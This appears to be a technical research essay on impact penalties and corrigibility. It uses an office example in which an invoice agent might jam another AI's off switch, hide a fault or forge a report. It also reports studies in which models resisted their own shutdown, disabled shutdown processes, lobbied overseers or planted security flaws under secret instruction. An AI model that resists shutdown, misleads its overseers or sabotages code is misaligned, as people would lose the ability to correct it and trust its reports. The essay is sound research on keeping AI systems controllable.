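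A malicious principal is harder to handle. If a gang runs the second AI to send out false invoices, counting through the principal means counting the gang's goals. The designer could give such principals a weight of zero, but the agent would have to recognise them. Suppose the thousand users are either all honest or all members of the gang, and let $p$ be the probability that the agent assigns to their being honest. With the starting-state baseline, the expected penalty for allowing the shutdown is $500p$ per step. This is less than the 0.9 for jamming only if $p$ is below 0.0018, so the agent would have to be more than 99.8% sure of the fraud to prefer allowing the shutdown. With the inaction baseline, the agent doesn't need to estimate $p$, because the penalty for allowing the shutdown is always 0.

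The corrector can also be malicious. The formula doesn't distinguish an intruder who seizes the switch to turn off the second AI from a regulator who wants it off. If the penalty assigns the intruder a weight, it discourages the agent from protecting the switch against them. Anthropic's constitution doesn't ask Claude to obey whoever has gained control over its model weights or training, and it lets Claude object to a correction through legitimate channels but not resist by lying or sabotage. The first rule depends on how someone gained power and the second on how Claude opposes them, and an impact penalty has no term for either. A designer could reserve the corrector's weight for people with proper authority, but the agent would then need to know the law and the company's rules well enough to identify them.

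### An AI that has stopped serving its principal

The second AI may have a good principal but no longer serve it. Suppose it has stopped arranging instalments and uses its access to the company's accounts for something else. The user's loss from a shutdown then depends on what the designer chose to measure. If the penalty uses what the user *could* do with an obedient second AI, a shutdown still counts as a loss of 0.5. If it uses a forecast of what the second AI will do, the goal of arranging instalments is worth 0 whether the system is on or off.

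With the forecast and a starting-state baseline, the user has lost 0.5 compared with the start whether or not the agent jams the switch. Jamming it would only add the regulator's loss of 0.9, so the agent has no reason to do it for its own sake. But the agent could remove the loss of 0.5 by repairing the second AI itself. With a thousand users, a repair would save 500 per step, which would justify keeping the regulator away from the switch while the agent made the repair. Under the inaction baseline the agent has no such reason, because the second AI would have stopped serving the users anyway.

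A forecast helps only if the agent notices that something is wrong, and written rules are of limited use in noticing this. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals. An agent that relied on such documents to determine whom the second AI serves could keep protecting a service that no longer existed.

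### AI systems that direct other AI systems

Suppose the second AI hands its letters to ten further systems, one for each language. The Finnish writer takes its instructions from the second AI, which might suggest that the second AI is its principal. If the second AI were given its own weight because it was a principal, the penalty would again count an AI's options directly. Shutting down the Finnish writer would remove one of the second AI's options, and the penalty would count that loss even if the company wanted the writer shut down.

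To prevent this, the designer has to trace each chain of instructions up to a person or an organisation. Anthropic's constitution allows for a similar distinction, since other AI agents can take part in a conversation without being Claude's principals. Two systems that only direct each other, with no person above them, have no principal in the relevant sense, and the abandoned server is the right comparison.

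The penalty should also sum over the company's goals, not over its AI systems. Producing letters in Finnish requires both the writer and the AI that directs it, but it is one goal and so counts once. If the penalty counted each AI's usefulness to the company separately, the same letters would count twice, and each AI added to the chain would make a correction's impact look larger.

Chains cause a different problem when the low-impact agent gives the instructions. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Stuart Armstrong asks whether a penalty still works if the agent creates an independent *subagent* that acts on its behalf. That depends partly on whether the penalty's formula refers to the agent itself. Armstrong calls penalties that do *indexical*. Attainable utility is indexical because it measures how much utility this particular agent could attain. A non-indexical penalty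 might compare the expected values of a long list of facts about the world, regardless of who changed them.

Armstrong finds that, with the inaction baseline, a subagent makes no difference to a non-indexical penalty, which covers the subagent's effects as fully as the agent's own. A penalty tied to the agent's own options can miss the subagent's effects, since the subagent's abilities are not the agent's. Armstrong's summary of the series adds that, under the same baseline, subagents mostly neutralise penalties on *gaining* power but not penalties on *losing* it. This is a bigger problem for attainable utility, which is meant to keep agents from becoming too powerful, than for relative reachability, which is meant to keep states within reach.

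Victoria Krakovna had pointed out that the baseline matters as well as the measure, and Armstrong agreed. According to the comments below the post, a designer using the stepwise baseline with rollouts can choose auxiliary rewards that any subagent is bound to affect, so that the forecast reflects the subagent when the agent creates it. From then on, the agent is in much the same position as under an inaction baseline that starts at that moment. Armstrong argued that restrictions on the agent's *power* then become restrictions on what the subagent actually *does*, which leaves the subagent free to acquire abilities that the penalty would have denied the agent.

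For the office, this is a reason to count people's options instead of the agent's own. If a helper of the invoice agent jammed the switch, the regulator would lose the ability to turn the second AI off, just as if the invoice agent had jammed the switch itself. With the inaction baseline and a penalty that includes the regulator, the invoice agent would therefore lose $\beta w_R$ at every step in both cases. With the stepwise baseline, it would be penalized once, when it created the helper, and only if its forecast included the jam.

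## Protecting the power to correct directly

However designers attribute the second AI's options, the agent still has a reason to obstruct the corrector in some situations. Instead of relying on attribution, designers could leave other AI systems out of the penalty, exempt human corrections from it, add a separate term for people's power to correct AI systems, or rank that power above everything else the agent pursues. Two cases are useful for comparing these remedies: the jammed switch, and the agent that notices a fault in the second AI and knows that the employee will shut that AI down if the agent reports the fault.

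### Leaving other AI systems out

The designer has to remove the second AI's options from the sum and also delete the second AI from the description of the world that the penalty uses. If the designer only removes the options, a permanent shutdown still puts half the states of the office out of the agent's reach, a loss of 1/2. With both changes, the shutdown affects nothing that the penalty measures, so the agent has no reason to prevent it under any baseline.

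The designer can keep the switch in the description as a piece of office equipment that either works or doesn't. If the agent jams it permanently, every state with a working switch becomes unreachable, for an undiscounted loss of 1/2, while allowing the shutdown has no penalty. This achieves the result people want by treating the switch like any other breakable object, such as a vase, but it doesn't discourage the agent from locking the switch with its own password.

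This remedy also works well in the reporting case. The agent receives no penalty for a shutdown that follows its report, so it has no reason to stay silent or to jam the switch first. It also receives no penalty for a forged report.

The drawback is that the penalty no longer protects the second AI from accidents. If the agent moves that AI's files and a clean-up program deletes them, customers' letters go unanswered, but the penalty is zero. The designer could count the answered letters instead of the AI that writes them, but that is counting through the principal again, which brings back the penalty for the shutdown. Ordinary access permissions on the files would probably work better, since they don't depend on the agent's reward.

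Permissions on the switch may be necessary even if the penalty excludes other AI systems. Some models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* disabled shutdown processes by changing system settings, without any impact penalty to motivate them, so the exclusion would not prevent this kind of behaviour.

### Exempting human corrections

Here the penalty still counts the second AI's options, but when an authorised person orders a correction, the software moves the baseline to the state the correction would produce. With direct counting and a starting-state baseline, this reduces the penalty for allowing the shutdown from $10\beta$ to zero. The penalty for accidentally destroying the second AI remains $10\beta$.

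If the software waits until the second AI is off to update the baseline, a successful jam prevents the update and has no penalty, so an agent that gains anything from the second AI's survival will jam the switch. If the software updates the baseline when the employee gives the order, an every-change penalty for the jam is $10\beta$, but a losses-only penalty is still zero.

The agent can report a fault without penalty, because the shutdown that follows is the employee's decision. But it can also send the employee a false report to get rid of an AI that hinders its work. Turner pointed out this risk in his 2018 post on clinginess.

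Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* takes the related approach of compensating the agent for being corrected. In his simulated car factory, people decide after six steps that they want no more petrol cars and press a button. From then on, each petrol car earns −2 instead of 2. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without compensation, it lobbied for delay whenever it had any lobbying power. Holtman could stop the lobbying by changing the reward for electric cars after the press, but only by setting it to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

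His solution makes the agent calculate the adjustment itself. At the moment of the press it receives

$$f = V_N - V_S,$$

where $V_N$ is the value it could have expected under its old reward function and $V_S$ is the value it can expect under the new one. The payment covers the difference exactly, so the agent gains nothing by changing when people press the button. With this payment, it stopped lobbying at all five levels of lobbying power in the comparison. Holtman also proved that such an agent follows the old reward function before the press and the new one afterwards in a broad class of worlds, provided that it can keep its reward function intact.

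The proof concerns the agent's own button, but a designer could try the same idea with the second AI's switch. Suppose the shutdown would reduce the invoice agent's reward by $10\beta$ through penalties and by 0.1 through lost invoices. Adding $10\beta + 0.1$ to its reward at the shutdown would leave it equally well off whether or not the second AI was shut down, so it would have no motive to jam the switch, mislead the employee, or hide or invent a fault. But to calculate this compensation, the agent would have to estimate the reward it would have received if the second AI had kept running, and nobody could check that estimate.

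Indifference is also fragile. Holtman's agent left the button alone if disabling it reduced that step's production by 1%. If production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and if production rose by 1%, it pressed or disabled the button. Designers therefore have to make sure that tampering leaves the agent worse off. An indifferent agent also prepares badly for corrections. In one simulation, just before the button press, the agent stopped production to build an improvement for petrol cars that it never used.

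Any exemption requires the agent to recognise a genuine correction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures and safeguards in AI agents, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anybody's instructions, including malicious ones. According to the review, nobody has yet solved the problem of building an agent that defers to legitimate authority and still resists misuse.

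Cryptography offers a partial answer. Holtman suggests that people keep sending the agent messages that permit it to continue, signed with a private key it doesn't know. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a press of the stop button. The company could similarly sign its orders to shut down the second AI, although a thief who had stolen the key could sign them too. And while Holtman's agent stops when a signed message is missing, the agent in the office would count an unsigned shutdown as damage, so it might resist an employee who pulled the plug in an emergency.

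### A separate term for the power to correct

A designer can also measure people's power to correct AI systems directly. For each AI system $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the system is off or if authorised people can switch it off without the agent's help, and 0 otherwise. The designer then subtracts

$$\kappa \sum_i \max\big(0,\; c_i(s'_t) - c_i(s_t)\big)$$

from the agent's reward, where $\kappa$ is the weight of the term. A system that is already off has to count as 1, or the shutdown itself would register as a loss of control. The condition about the agent's help rules out the password.

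The next table adds this term to a losses-only penalty with direct counting. In the first three rows, the employee is already planning the shutdown, and in the last two, nobody plans one until the agent reports a fault.

| The agent's course | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows the planned shutdown | $10\beta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Jams the switch | $10\kappa$ | $10\kappa$ | $\kappa$ |
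| Talks the employee out of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports a fault and allows the shutdown | $8.1\beta$ | $8.1\beta$ | $0.81\beta$ |
| Jams the switch, then reports the fault | $10\kappa$ | $10\kappa$ | $\kappa$ |

If $\kappa$ is larger than $\beta$, the agent does better by allowing the shutdown than by jamming the switch under every baseline. It also no longer gains by jamming the switch before a report, which only requires $\kappa$ to exceed $0.81\beta$. But the agent still incurs no penalty for staying silent or persuading the employee. The term therefore works best if the designer also leaves the second AI's options out of the impact penalty, which removes the agent's reasons to do either.

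If those options stay in the penalty, $\kappa$ may have to be very large. With a thousand users who each lose half their goals, it would have to be about 400 times $\beta$ to stop the agent from jamming the switch before reporting a fault. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a more general form of this problem, in which an AI whose goal is the welfare of a whole population can manipulate the few people able to overrule it. If only those few are worse off, the AI's loss is proportional to their share of the population. Under Clark's assumptions, this deters the AI only if that share is at least as large as the fraction of its goal that it would gain. If two people in a thousand can overrule the AI, it gains by manipulating them whenever this achieves more than an extra 0.2% of the goal.

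Attaching $\kappa$ to each AI system instead of each person stops the term from shrinking as the population grows, although the users' losses weighed against it still grow. Clark's argument also assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expects correction to improve its work has a reason to keep correction possible, however few people are in charge.

A very large weight is also dangerous. Holtman tested an agent that could accept extra petrol cars as a bribe for removing its own compensation term. It refused four cars but accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars. But he warns that in a more complex world such an agent might devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites, or give in to barely credible threats.

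With a starting-state baseline and a large $\kappa$, anyone could extort the invoice agent by threatening to break the second AI's switch. An inaction baseline prevents this, because the switch would also break if the agent did nothing. But it also leaves the agent with no reason to repair the switch or protect it from an intruder. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the original 2015 definition of corrigibility included a tendency to repair broken safety measures such as shutdown buttons.

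### Adjusting the weight during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a way to avoid fixing the weight in advance. The method updates the weight of its penalty, which is based on several overseers' scores, after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ measures the harm done on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a harmful action with $\ell_t = 1$ raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful action.

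If $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the cautious action, the average harm over the first $t+1$ actions is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it assumes that the cautious action is harmless and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it. The guarantee is weak at first. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1 and the weight starts at 0, a target of 5% guarantees only that the average harm over the first hundred actions is at most 16%.

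In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Sonnet had a 50% chance of receiving a secret instruction to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project.

| Setting | Selected patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
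| Always the cautious patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets but considerably reduced the number of issues solved. The loss was smaller in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game with moral choices, where a target of 15% reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without reducing the reward. A gridworld test compared the method with ordinary attainable utility preservation at a fixed weight, in an environment where the risk of harm changed with the seasons. At almost the same rate of harm, the method earned a reward of 70 with its adjustable weight, compared with 62 for the fixed weight.

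The penalty in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* doesn't include other agents' options. The overseers are AI systems, but they score only the agent's actions. A designer could ask one of them to score whether people can still switch off every AI in the office, and the method would then adjust that score's weight along with the others.

The method would be a poor safeguard against a jammed switch, though, because it raises the weight only after someone has noticed the harm, and by then the employee has permanently lost control of the second AI. A 5% target would also allow one jam in every twenty actions. The paper warns that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. It seems more useful for reports, where the company can correct mistakes and learn from them.

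### Ranking correction above everything else

A designer can avoid having to find the right weight by ranking correction above all other considerations. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains why a finite bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction isn't enough. The bonus has to exceed whatever the agent could gain on its tasks by disobeying, so it has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus also fails, because every total that includes it is infinite, so the agent can't tell a good way of doing its tasks from a bad one.

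They propose a *lexicographic* order, in which the agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties. If people's power to correct any AI comes first in the order, the agent never jams the switch, whatever $\beta$ is and however many users the second AI has. It doesn't jam the switch before reporting a fault either.

Strict priority is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that ranks "do not kill" first and so can't drive to fetch a coffee, because any drive might kill someone. They reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer, and that people can prepare for its consequences, just as they keep a qualified pilot on board in case the autopilot switches off.

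That reply is convincing for an agent that receives an instruction to shut itself down. It is weaker for another AI's shutdown switch, because the agent has to predict how its work will affect that switch. If every invoice it files raises the chance of a fault in the switch by one in a million, strict priority means it files none. The designer could treat very small differences as ties, but would then have to choose a threshold.

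### Nayebi's five objectives

Nayebi has developed this remedy furthest. His agent plays a version of Garber and colleagues' off-switch game in which it can also send messages. The agent adds up five scores, weighted by $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$.

| Rank | Objective | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the switch | Minus any change in the expected chance that the off switch works |
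| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise |
| 4 | Low impact | Minus the average change in the auxiliary values |
| 5 | The task | Between $-B$ and $B$ |

The weights decrease from first to last and have to satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{min}|}\alpha_5,$$

where $|c_{min}|$ is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. If $B$ is 1 and $|c_{min}|$ is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are sufficient. Finite weights can produce a strict ranking here because every score has a limit.

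The proof for a single round replaces an agent that sometimes acts without approval with one that waits. This raises the deference score by 2, which adds 68 to the total with these weights. Changes in the other scores can lower the total by at most $2 \times 22 + 21 + 2 = 67$, so waiting is always better. Similar substitutions rule out lies and avoidable impact. Nayebi concludes that the best policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task.

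The guarantee for several rounds has stricter conditions. It allows for small errors in learning and planning, and limits the probability of a violation based on the size of those errors. But the weights can satisfy its conditions only if the discount factor is below 1/3 at best, and the office example uses 0.9. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which means capping their size. As in *Human Control*, a good outcome also depends on the human's vigilance. In one of Nayebi's examples, a perfectly obedient agent does harm every time because the human approves everything.

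The clause against interfering with a switch covers only the agent's own switch. Another clause holds any sub-agent it creates to the same conditions, so a helper of the invoice agent would have to accept its own shutdown. The second AI is independent, so neither clause covers its switch. The deference objective protects that switch indirectly to some extent, because the invoice agent would have to ask for approval before jamming anything. This protection works only if the employee understands what they are approving, and approving every action would take up much of the time the agent was meant to save. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* calls such losses of performance a safety tax.

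A designer could extend the switch objective to the second AI. But that objective penalises every change, so it would penalise the agent as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. A version that penalised only losses would remove the penalty for repairs without giving the agent a reason to make them.

The reporting case is worse than before. In Nayebi's proof, the agent chooses the truthful message with the least impact, and sending no message also satisfies the truthfulness objective. He acknowledges that a true message can leave out crucial information. If the auxiliary values include the second AI's options and the employee would act on a report at once, only reporting has an impact. Because impact ranks above the task, no task reward within the limit $B$ can then make the agent report the fault.

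Leaving the second AI out of the impact term would solve this. The designer could also treat information as part of the power to correct, since an employee who doesn't know about a fault can't act on it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which proposes a way to make an agent with any goal accept changes to that goal, cites earlier work that requires an AI to keep people informed enough to request a shutdown when it would help. But under an inaction baseline, the employee's ignorance is the default, so the AI doesn't reduce the employee's power by staying silent. The designer would have to reward useful reports, and then deal with an agent that sends too many.

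Designers of language models usually set priorities through instructions, not weights. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stating that this instruction took priority over all others reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Benavoli and colleagues add that most models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's messages. These tests concerned a model's own shutdown, so they don't show whether the same instructions would protect another AI's off switch.
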